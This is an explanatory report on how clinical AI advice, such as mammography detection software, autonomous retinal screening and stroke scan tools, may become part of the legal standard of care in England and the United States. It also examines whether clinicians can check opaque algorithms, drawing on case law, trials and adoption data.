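# How AI Diagnostic Advice Becomes a Standard of Care, and Whether Clinicians Can Check It When the Algorithm Is Opaque

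## What is a standard of care, and what does clinical AI add to it?

Clinical AI is software that uses patterns in patient data to detect, predict or help manage disease. Most of it is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician information or a recommendation about one patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. The standard of care is the level of care that the law requires of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances, and a clinician who falls short of it and so injures a patient is liable for negligence. Courts determine that level largely from what doctors do and consider acceptable. If software changes medical practice, it can therefore change, over time, what the law requires of doctors, including those who would rather not use it.

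In a hypothetical case, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. The drug t-PA can dissolve the clot that causes most strokes, but it makes a bleed in the brain worse, so the doctors first order a CT scan to look for bleeding. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist looks, sees no bleeding and reports none, so the treating physician gives the t-PA. But the patient does have a bleed, and the drug worsens it, causing irreversible brain damage. The patient sues the radiologist.

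Researchers at Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall universities invented this case for an experiment with mock jurors. Real cases are hard to study because most malpractice claims settle out of court or take years to litigate, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The case raises two questions. Did the standard of care require the radiologist to follow the AI, and could she have checked it? AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the researchers told their jurors a radiologist owes the skill "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". The answer to the first question therefore depends on how other radiologists treat such a flag. As for the second, she could look at the scan again, but if the software showed her only a flag, she could not tell from the flag itself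 whether it was correct or a false alarm.

### The legal and the clinical sense

Doctors also use "standard of care" to mean a treatment that medical experts accept as proper for a disease and that health professionals widely use, as the National Cancer Institute's dictionary entry *standard of care* defines it. The legal phrase describes a person's conduct, so a doctor can meet one standard without meeting the other. A doctor who withholds the usual drug from a patient who is allergic to it has departed from the clinical standard but met the legal one. Prescribing the usual drug at ten times the dose roughly follows the clinical standard but breaches the legal one. Some researchers who design clinical trials avoid the phrase because of this difference. *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions* quotes one group that chose "usual care"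 to escape the "legal or normative implications".

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) points out that lawyers use "standard of care" to mean both the benchmark (what a reasonable person would do) and the particular actions that the benchmark requires at a given time. The benchmark stays the same, but the required actions change with society's expectations. If AI becomes part of the standard of care, using it will become one of those required actions.

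### What courts ask

The leading English case is *Bolam* (1957). A patient fractured his pelvis on both sides during electroconvulsive therapy. According to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, he complained that his doctor had not given him a relaxant drug, restrained him or warned him of the risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". Doctors at the time differed over relaxants and restraint, and the hospital won. The test protects doctors who hold a minority view within the profession. *Differentiating Negligent Standards of Care in Diagnosis* (Liddell, Skopek and colleagues, 2022) explains that where responsible doctors disagree, the judge may not simply pick the opinion he or she prefers.

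In *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords limited that deference. Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho had suffered catastrophic brain damage after respiratory failure led to cardiac arrest, and the dispute was over the failure to intubate him (put a breathing tube into his airway). The hospital won again, but the Lords held that a court may, in rare cases, reject a body of medical opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, and that experts who defend a practice must have weighed its risks against its benefits. Berz notes that English courts have since relied on *Bolitho* to scrutinise doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology.

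American courts first based the standard of care on custom, meaning what clinicians in a field ordinarily do. Pearson, in *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases*, called this the "well-nigh universal rule" and concluded that the profession sets its own legal standard. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* contrasts this treatment of doctors with the rule for other trades in *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats without radios. Judge Learned Hand held there that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt new equipment, so its custom cannot conclusively determine what care the law requires. The usual justification for deferring to doctors' custom, described in *Regarded as Competent* (Nikolic, 2026), is that lay jurors cannot evaluate a professional's methods from scratch. The American Law Institute's 2024 restatement of malpractice law loosens the tie to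 custom, but *Customary Corruption* (Satz and Vertinsky, 2025) examined decided cases and statutes and found that custom is still critical in most states and often decisive.

Neither tradition asks directly whether a machine is more accurate than the doctor. Both ask what competent doctors do, or would defend.

The closest English precedent for a misread scan is *Penney*, in which laboratory screeners had reported cervical smears as negative when the slides contained abnormal cells. The Court of Appeal asked three questions. What was there to see on the slide? Could a screener exercising reasonable care have failed to see it? And could a reasonably competent screener, knowing what was there, have treated the slide as negative? The judge decides the first as a question of fact, and *Bolam* and *Bolitho* govern the other two. In the stroke case, an AI flag seems likely to bear most on the second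 question, because it is harder for an expert to testify that a careful radiologist could miss a bleed after software had flagged one. This is a guess about how courts would reason. Price and colleagues (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, knew of no American case that directly addressed how using an AI system alters the standard of care.

Judges have also disagreed about whether courts should defer to medical opinion in such cases. In *Muller*, where a pathologist missed a skin cancer on a biopsy slide, the judge thought that a pure diagnosis is either right or wrong and so leaves no room for a responsible body of mistaken opinion, though precedent bound him to apply *Bolitho* anyway. Liddell and colleagues reject the idea that pure diagnosis is different, because a pathologist weighs the colour and position of the cells, the patient's history and the harm of a false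 alarm, and reasonable doctors can weigh these differently. If reading an image were only a matter of being right or wrong, clinicians would have a strong reason to follow a more accurate AI system, but accuracy becomes a weaker reason the more judgement the reading involves.

### What the software puts in front of the clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only a subset of health-care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Radiology dominates that subset. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common application was quantitative image analysis. (Authorisation is not evidence that hospitals use a product or that it performs well there, a caution in *Growth, Specialty Distribution,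 and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.)

Image-detection software marks a suspicious region on a scan. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* lists products for breast lesions, lung nodules and tooth decay. This kind of output is the easiest to dispute because the clinician can look at the same spot and form her own view.

Triage software changes the order in which clinicians see patients or sends an alert, and it may not show them a finding. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* covers two studies in which software sorted head scans for bleeding before a radiologist read them. In one, the radiologists did not know that the software had moved some scans up the queue, and the median time to a report on non-urgent scans that it flagged fell from 512 minutes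 to 19. In the other, they could see which scans it had flagged. A radiologist who doesn't know that the queue was reordered has no recommendation to accept or reject, but the software still affects her patients, including any whose bleeds it misses and who stay at the back of the queue.

A risk score gives a probability or a category. One FDA product type estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from images, and its makers do not intend it to detect cancer or to guide the reading of the images. The clinician has little to compare the output with. A score of 8% may have been right even if the woman never develops cancer.

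A language-model assistant answers a typed question or works from the patient's record, and returns prose, such as a list of possible diagnoses, a summary or a draft plan. It can also give reasons, but the same model generates them, and they may not reflect how it produced the answer. An autonomous test goes furthest, because it reports a result that no clinician has interpreted, which the doctor receives much as she would a blood count. For example, some screening software for diabetic eye disease reads photographs of the retina and returns a decision on whether to refer the patient.

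### How often a tool is wrong

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool clears, and the false-positive rate is the share of that same group whom it wrongly flags. Calculating these rates requires knowing who has the disease. A clinician has the tool's result but doesn't know whether her patient has the disease, so two other figures are more useful to her: the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong, and the false omission rate, the share of negative results that are wrong.

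The two pairs of figures can look wildly different for the same tool. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9% (a specificity of 91%). Among 10,000 patients:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool positive | 90 | 891 | 981 |
| Tool negative | 10 | 9,009 | 9,019 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 981 people with a positive result, 90 have the disease, or about 9%. The false discovery rate is about 91%. The false omission rate is 10 in 9,019, or about 0.1%. In general, the chance that a positive result is right equals

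(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. Healthy people so outnumber sick ones in this example that a small error rate among the healthy swamps the correct alarms.

In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same tool will produce 1,800 correct alarms and 720 false ones for every 10,000 patients. A positive result is now right about 71% of the time, and the false omission rate has risen to 2.7%. To judge how seriously to take a flag, a radiologist therefore needs to know how common the condition is among similar patients, as well as the tool's sensitivity and specificity. Even a flag that is probably wrong may deserve a second look, since in the first setting it raised the chance of disease from 1% to 9%.

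Developers often report one summary figure instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which combines sensitivity and specificity across every possible cut-off. Berz warns that a high score on such a measure does not by itself show that a tool is safe.

### Opacity, validation and verification

Measuring a model's error rate only requires counting its results, but finding out why it flagged a particular scan requires understanding how it works. A model is opaque when its user cannot follow how it gets from input to output, and people often confuse two reasons for this.

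A model can be opaque because it is secret or because it is complex. A company might keep a ten-item points score as a trade secret, but the arithmetic is simple, so publishing it would end the opacity. Publishing the millions of numbers inside a large neural network could still leave readers no better able to trace how a patch of grey pixels led to the word "abnormal". Complexity does not always make a model opaque, though. With patience, a reader can follow one case through a treatment protocol with two hundred branches. Disclosure rules can deal with secrecy but do little about opacity caused by complexity. Possible remedies for that are an interpretable model, which is simple enough in form that a person can read how each input changes the output, or a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact. Many commercial products are both secret and complex.

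In this report, validation means testing whether a model's outputs are right for real patients, and external validation means doing so with patients from places or times not represented in the training data. Verification means examining how the algorithm produces its outputs: its data, its target (what its developers trained it to predict), its code and its logic. Software engineers instead use verification to mean checking whether a program meets its written specification, and validation to mean checking whether it meets its users' needs.

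To validate the bleed detector, a hospital would run it on scans with confirmed diagnoses and count the errors. To verify it, someone would ask which hospitals' scans it learned from, who decided that those scans showed bleeding, and what the model responds to in an image. A detector could do well in validation but badly in verification if, for example, it had learned to recognise the portable scanner that one hospital keeps for its sickest patients. It would look accurate at that hospital and fail elsewhere. Price and colleagues leave open whether the law will expect physicians who cannot follow a system's reasoning to at least look into how its makers developed or validated it. Even a doctor who did so would learn only about the tool's general record, and would still have to judge the scan in front of her.

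A clinician may not check the software's output even when she could. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when the output is wrong. It can lead a clinician to act on a false alarm, or to stop searching because the software raised no alarm. Experiments have tried to measure how often each happens. The term describes the checking, not the outcome. If the radiologist in the stroke case had changed her report merely because a flag appeared, she would have shown automation bias, even though the change would have spared the patient the t-PA.

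## How does optional AI advice become expected practice?

In the United States and England, researchers, regulators, insurers, guideline panels, hospital managers and doctors each make a narrow decision about an AI tool, and each decision can make the tool a little harder to refuse. Nobody has the job of declaring it the standard of care. Products do not always follow the textbook order, which starts with trials and ends with customary use, and some skip steps or go through them in reverse. For example, most English stroke units had AI software helping to read brain scans before the national advisory body had decided whether the health service should use it.

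### The route from trial to custom

| Step | Who decides | What they usually want to see | What refusing the tool then costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Researchers and manufacturers | Accuracy, and sometimes patients' outcomes | Nothing |
| Regulatory clearance | In the US, the FDA | Safety and performance for the stated use | The excuse that the tool is unauthorised |
| Payment | Medicare, private insurers and the panel that writes billing codes | Clearance, published studies, some existing use | A fee |
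| Guideline | Panels of specialists, often with methodologists | A review of the published evidence | An explanation for departing from it |
| Quality measure | Bodies that score insurers and clinics | A service that someone can count | A lower score, unless the clinic provides the service another way |
| Hospital protocol or software default | Managers, department heads and IT staff | Cost, staffing, fit with existing systems | An override, which takes time and may leave a record |
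| Custom | Nobody in particular | Nothing | Standing apart from one's colleagues |

Most AI devices are cleared for the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA reviews the software's performance but does not normally ask for a trial showing that it improves patients' health.

Many guideline panels use a grading system called GRADE, which separates how sure the panel is of the evidence from how firmly it recommends something. A "conditional" recommendation means roughly that the panel would choose the tool for most patients but accepts that a reasonable clinic might not. That leeway is easy to lose once a manager turns the recommendation into a protocol or a scoring body turns it into a target.

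Making AI advice the default probably gets less scrutiny than any other step. If a hospital sets its software to analyse every head scan, radiologists receive its advice without choosing to consult it and can decide only whether to disagree.

Trials and guidelines can reflect evidence of benefit, although a trial may measure only the software's accuracy and a guideline panel may have little evidence to review. Payment, quality measures and defaults can make AI advice expected practice well before its benefit is shown, because the people who set them are mostly considering other questions. Custom, which courts rely on, can get the furthest ahead of the evidence because a practice can become customary without any.

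### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Older mammography software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious areas on the image for a radiologist to consider. The FDA approved the first system in 1998. The rules for using CAD kept the radiologist in charge, at least on paper. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, she must read the images herself before seeing the marks and must not drop a finding of her own because the software did not mark it.

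The same review describes promising early evidence. In a 2000 study of past mammograms, radiologists had a false-negative rate of 21%, and CAD could have cut it by 77%. That reduction depends on radiologists acting on the correct marks, which is difficult when nearly all the marks are wrong. Freer and Ulissey, who tried the software in practice, found that radiologists rejected 97.4% of its marks. They also reported finding 19.5% more cancers with CAD, while the share of women called back for further tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. But their radiologists read each scan unaided before looking again with the marks, so the software could increase the number of cancers found but could hardly reduce it. This design can't show whether radiologists read less carefully the first time because they expect help the second time.

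Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65, raised its payment for mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2002. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton and colleagues, 2013) reports that CAD use among Medicare patients rose from 3.6% of screening mammograms in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006. *How Widely Is Computer-Aided Detection Used in Screening and Diagnostic Mammography?* (Rao and colleagues, 2010) puts the figure at 74% for 2008. *A review of the current state of the computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) systems* lists "increased profitability of breast imaging" among the reasons for adoption, along with better detection rates and the time that clinics save by not needing a second reader.

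The first large test of CAD in ordinary American practice came in 2007, when it was already widespread. Fenton's team followed 222,135 women at 43 clinical sites between 1998 and 2002, according to NEJM Clinician, and seven of those sites introduced CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The chance that a positive reading was right fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reported that biopsies rose by 19.7% and the cancer detection rate did not change. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* quotes Fenton calling it unfortunate that the software had "proliferated so widely before we are certain of its benefits".

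Not everyone accepted this. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet's group found CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small rise in recalls. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, compared one reader using CAD with two readers. The single reader found 198 of 227 cancers and the pair found 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). Two readers usually find more cancers than one, so this suggests that CAD can help a lone reader under trial conditions. The trial did not show whether CAD was helping the American radiologists whom insurers were paying to use it.

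Lehman and colleagues (2015) answered that more directly in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009:

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 4.1 | 4.1 |

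The study did not randomise the women, so the facilities with CAD may have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. But Lehman's team also looked at radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, and their sensitivity was significantly lower when they used it. The team put the cost of the software at more than $400 million a year.

By then most American screening mammograms went through CAD, and a clinic without it would have been unusual. Since 2017 the main mammography billing codes have covered CAD "when performed" within a single price, which ended the separate fee fifteen years after Medicare's increase. The change removed one incentive to buy the software without giving clinics that already had it a reason to switch it off.

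### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, and early treatment often prevents vision loss. About 60% of people with diabetes do not get routine eye exams, according to Diabetes Education Services' *Taking A New Look at Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. An AI system that reads retinal photographs in a family doctor's office may therefore examine patients who would otherwise get no exam, and improving on no exam is much easier than improving on a radiologist's reading.

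In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), the first autonomous test of this kind, based on a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* that it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for more-than-mild disease. The software's accuracy alone was a poor guide to CAD because a radiologist interpreted the marks. It is the right measure for IDx-DR, which works without a clinician interpreting the images, but this also means that nobody is there to catch a miss. If a quarter of patients have the disease, about 4.5% of the system's negative results would be wrong, and a patient with a wrong all-clear may wait a year for the next test. The trial did not measure whether screening with the system saved anyone's sight.

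A billing code for automated retinal analysis at the point of care, 92229, took effect in 2021, and Medicare set a national rate for it the next year. The National Committee for Quality Assurance scores American health insurers on a set of measures called HEDIS, which includes the share of members with diabetes who have had an eye exam. Retinal photographs read by an AI system count toward this measure. An insurer with a poor score therefore has a reason to want retinal cameras in doctors' offices, whether or not the doctors want them.

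The American Diabetes Association endorsed AI for retinal screening with conditions. The association says a committee of clinicians, methodologists and others updates its diabetes standards every year. Diabetes Education Services summarises the 2026 edition as recommending retinal photography for people who cannot see an eye-care professional in person, with AI as a way to interpret the images. The association has also asked such programmes to provide timely access to a full eye exam for patients who need one. AI is therefore an acceptable option for patients who might otherwise go unscreened, but sending patients to an optometrist remains acceptable too.

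AEYE Health, which sells a competing system, describes the same standards more expansively, as an endorsement of autonomous AI and a "strategic move to decentralize diagnostics". It also writes about embedding AI screening in the routine primary care workflow. Doctors who hear about a guideline mainly from salespeople could easily conclude that it expects them to use AI, when it only gives them the option.

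Few doctors seem to have done so. Wu and colleagues (2023) counted insurance claims in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*. AI for diabetic eye disease was one of only two uses of medical AI that had passed 10,000 claims, but roughly 38 million Americans have diabetes. Claims miss unbilled screenings, and use has presumably grown since 2023. Even so, five years after FDA authorisation, the tool was still far from customary, despite having a prospective trial, a billing code, a place in a quality measure and a mention in the leading guideline. One likely reason is that a clinic has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find the time, whereas CAD fitted into work that radiologists were already doing and earned them extra money.

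### AI-supported mammography after the Swedish trial

Current mammography software has much better evidence behind it than CAD had when it spread, mainly from a Swedish randomised trial called MASAI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's primary results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

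Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to the protocol described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

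The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which is a screening programme's closest measure of the cancers it misses. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
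| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers was not. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse on interval cancers. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it passed with an upper bound just below the limit of 1.20. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth. Yet ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* opens with the claim that the method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. Results tend to be stated with more certainty like this as they move from journals to the people who buy software.

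The firmer findings are still impressive. Radiologists using AI found more cancers with no more false alarms, and earlier results from the trial, also covered by ecancer, showed a 44% cut in their reading workload. Some of the extra cancers may never have harmed the women who had them, and the trial did not test whether fewer women die. It also compared AI with a pair of radiologists. Gromet described double reading as unaffordable for most American practices in 2008, and a single reader is still the norm there. MASAI therefore doesn't show how much an American radiologist who reads alone would gain by adding the software.

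Some screening programmes had not waited for the trial. The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, began using AI in November 2021. In the workflow Vejborg (2026) describes, the software counts as the first reader and one radiologist as the second for women with low risk scores, while two radiologists read everyone else's scans with AI assistance. A radiologist always makes the final decision. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared women screened before and after the change. An evaluation after nearly three years found that screening detected more cancers and produced fewer false positives, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. Before-and-after comparisons can attribute the effects of other changes to the software,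 but these results are in the same direction as MASAI's.

Several Swedish regions have also introduced AI-supported reading, as Nordic Life Science's *AI* (2026) reports. Norway and England are still running trials. Norway's trial plans to enrol 150,000 women and uses the same software as MASAI with a different cut-off, so that two radiologists read every scan scoring 8 or more, according to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*. England invited its first participants in November 2026. Its trial aims to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years and will test whether one specialist is enough for most scans, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. "AI-supported mammography" therefore covers arrangements that differ in how many people look at a given scan, and an expert witness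 who called it the accepted practice would have to say which arrangement she meant.

Guidelines have changed more slowly than the screening programmes quickest to adopt AI. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, contain two recommendations on AI. The panel suggests adding AI to double reading, but suggests not replacing double reading with a single radiologist supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty, and the panel decided on them in July 2023, before MASAI had reported its main outcome. MASAI saved work by giving most women one radiologist plus AI, so a clinic that copied the trial would have the support of a large randomised study but would go at least partly against a standing recommendation. The panel may well change its advice, but for now the guideline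 lags the evidence, which is the reverse of what happened with CAD.

The main American development concerns AI that predicts cancer risk rather than detecting cancer. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres whose guidelines American doctors and insurers follow closely, added AI to its breast guidance in 2026. Radiology Business' *New guidelines recommend AI-based breast cancer risk assessments* reports that the recommendation covers five-year risk scores calculated from routine mammograms, with 1.7% as the threshold for considering further steps. A sales brochure could cite both this recommendation and MASAI as proof that guidelines back AI in mammography, although the recommendation does not support AI detection and MASAI does not support the risk scores.

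### Stroke software in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service on which treatments and technologies to use. By the time its committee finished its guidance on AI that helps clinicians read brain scans after a suspected stroke, 99 of England's 107 stroke units were already using such AI and the others were preparing to install it, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*.

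The evidence did not match that enthusiasm. Of 13 products, nine had no published studies that met the reviewers' criteria. The reviewers initially found 15 studies of accuracy, all of which tested the software alone, although its makers intend clinicians to use it alongside their own reading. In one study the software failed to process 20 of 176 scans. Most studies comparing hospitals before and after installation reported faster treatment, but stroke units were making other changes at the same time. Nobody had measured how accurate doctors were when using the software, so the reviewers had to ask clinical experts to estimate this for their cost-effectiveness model.

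NICE did not recommend routine use, but thought it inappropriate to tell hospitals to stop. NICE's *Recommendations* allow three products (e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz) while researchers gather more evidence, and restrict the other ten to research. A healthcare professional must review every scan, and hospitals should keep the reporting procedures they used before the software. Clinicians "should be cautious when changing their findings based on software results". An English radiologist who trusted her own reading over the software's flag could at least cite that sentence.

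The committee suspected that much of the benefit came from sending scans quickly between hospitals, which has little to do with AI. This lets a specialist at a large centre look at a patient's images and decide whether to accept a transfer. Several stakeholders told NICE that existing NHS systems could not do this without expensive upgrades. A hospital may therefore keep the software for image sharing and receive the algorithm's opinion as part of the package. It would be a mistake to count such a hospital as having been won over by AI diagnosis.

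Adoption before proper testing also made the software harder to test. NICE's reviewers warned that such wide use limits the scope for some kinds of high-quality research. Once nearly every stroke unit has the software, few units without it remain for comparison. The reviewers suggested that researchers instead reanalyse stored radiology reports from the period when hospitals were installing it.

### What doctors have taken up by themselves

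Language-model assistants have mostly spread without billing codes, guidelines or hospital approval, since a doctor can open one on her phone. The number of clinicians using OpenEvidence, an American service that answers medical questions, rose from 355 a month in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, contrasted this with electronic health records, which spread only after government regulation. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, though the company did not fund the study.

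Surveys show that physicians now commonly use AI. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, November 2026) reports a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Its summary puts current use at over 80%, but the detailed results show that this includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who had worked at least one use of AI into their practice rose from 48% in 2024 to 72%.

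Neither figure is a good measure of how often doctors use AI for diagnosis. The most common use in the association's survey was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% of respondents used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. If a patient claimed that her doctor missed a cancer and should have consulted AI, the 17% would be the more relevant number, although it combines all specialties and all kinds of tool.

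Clinicians' use of AI also exceeds their trust in it. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that in a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, 49% used AI for work and 37% considered AI tools trustworthy. Among American clinicians, 19% considered them trustworthy. Using AI could therefore become customary among clinicians who doubt it, which is hard to reconcile with the legal idea that custom reflects the profession's considered judgement.

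Doctors may also be using these assistants for the questions whose answers they are least able to check. In the OpenEvidence study, 51.9% of physicians' questions were about clinical decisions, and many fell outside the physician's own specialty. For instance, about 70% of surgeons' questions were not about surgery.

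## When would the law require a doctor to use AI or follow it?

Even if most doctors used AI, the law would not automatically require the rest to use it, or require any doctor to follow it. A patient could accuse her doctor of failing to use a tool, or of using it and wrongly rejecting its output. The radiologist in the stroke case had the software and disagreed with its flag. If a radiologist whose hospital had no such software missed the same bleed, her patient would have to argue that she, or more plausibly the hospital, should have had it.

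A duty to use a diagnostic tool does not imply a duty to follow its results. The law may expect a doctor to order a blood test and still allow her to discount a result that doesn't fit the patient. She might also have a duty to consider an AI system's output, which she could meet by looking at the scan again and recording why she disagreed. A duty to follow the output would trouble doctors much more, because it would change their decisions only when they thought the software was wrong.

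### An argument that courts will require AI

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predict that malpractice law will come to require AI diagnosis, and that patients may end up worse off as a result. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI will become demonstrably better than doctors at some diagnostic tasks.
2. Courts will then treat doctors and hospitals that do not use it as negligent, unless the cost is very high.
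3. Hospitals will not want to pay for both the AI and the doctors whose work it does. They will employ fewer of those doctors and eventually let the AI diagnose alone.
4. With few experts left to label new training data or notice errors, diagnosis may stop improving or get worse.

They do not claim that the decline in the last step is inevitable. Their worry is that nobody could be confident of avoiding it.

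For the first step, they count an AI system as better if it makes significantly fewer errors of one kind (misses or false alarms) and no more of the other. AI-supported screening met this standard in the MASAI trial, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial therefore supports using AI alongside a doctor but provides little evidence about AI working alone.

Berz cites mixed evidence on AI's accuracy. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, and groups that combined people with AI did better still. Other researchers found that models for hospital use missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. These results don't contradict each other, because the systems and tasks were different. They suggest that before a court acts on a claim that AI is better than doctors, it would need to know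 which tool was better, at what task and for which patients.

Berz also points out that doctors differ in skill. A tool that beats the average radiologist may not beat the one the patient is suing. This seems to weaken the argument only slightly, because negligence law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague and doesn't usually excuse her for being confident in her own talent. Differences in skill matter more for causation, because if an excellent radiologist would probably have made the same decision with the tool, her failure to use it did not injure anyone.

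### How courts have treated new technology

The second step requires courts to demand more of doctors than they customarily do. The main authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). A tug went to sea in 1928 without a working radio and so missed the storm warnings, and the trial court found that a radio would probably have prevented the loss. Suitable radios were inexpensive, but only some owners carried them. Judge Hand concluded that the owners who thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

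The Supreme Court of Washington applied this reasoning to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, an eye disease that can destroy sight, so the defendants had followed their specialty's usual practice. The court held that they should have tested the plaintiff anyway, because the test was cheap and the damage it could prevent was severe. Many people criticised the decision. Froomkin and colleagues call it a harbinger of things to come, which is generous given that no other court followed it directly.

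X-rays are a better precedent. In 1910 a Washington court heard that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and it declined to treat the failure to take one as conclusive proof of negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim. The requirement was clearly established by 1961. Froomkin and colleagues present this as a rapid change, although the cases they cite span half a century. Portable defibrillators for first responders were accepted faster. A working group of the American Heart Association endorsed them about ten years after the first clinical articles appeared, and by then studies had shown that they improved survival.

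Courts can also keep relying on a technology after the evidence for it weakens. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined these predictions, but Froomkin and colleagues report that malpractice verdicts based on the monitoring continued, and that hospitals use it in about 85% of American births. The same could easily have happened with CAD, the older mammography software. In 2006, a year before the first large study found no benefit, a patient's lawyer could have cited Medicare payment and majority use to argue that a radiologist who didn't use the software was careless.

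English courts can go beyond professional opinion under *Bolitho*. Berz cites *Marriott* (1999), in which the court found a doctor's decision not to refer a patient for further investigation logically indefensible, even though the likelihood of serious harm was small. The diagnostic technology in that case was already available. A court would find it harder to call a doctor's decision indefensible if the doctor had declined to use a new AI system whose reliability experts still disputed.

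### The American move from custom to reasonable care

American states differ in how much weight they give to customary medical practice. At one extreme, a Wisconsin decision quoted by Peters (2024) in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* held that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Under that rule, doctors could safely ignore an excellent AI system until most of their colleagues used it. They could also face pressure to use a poor one that had become popular.

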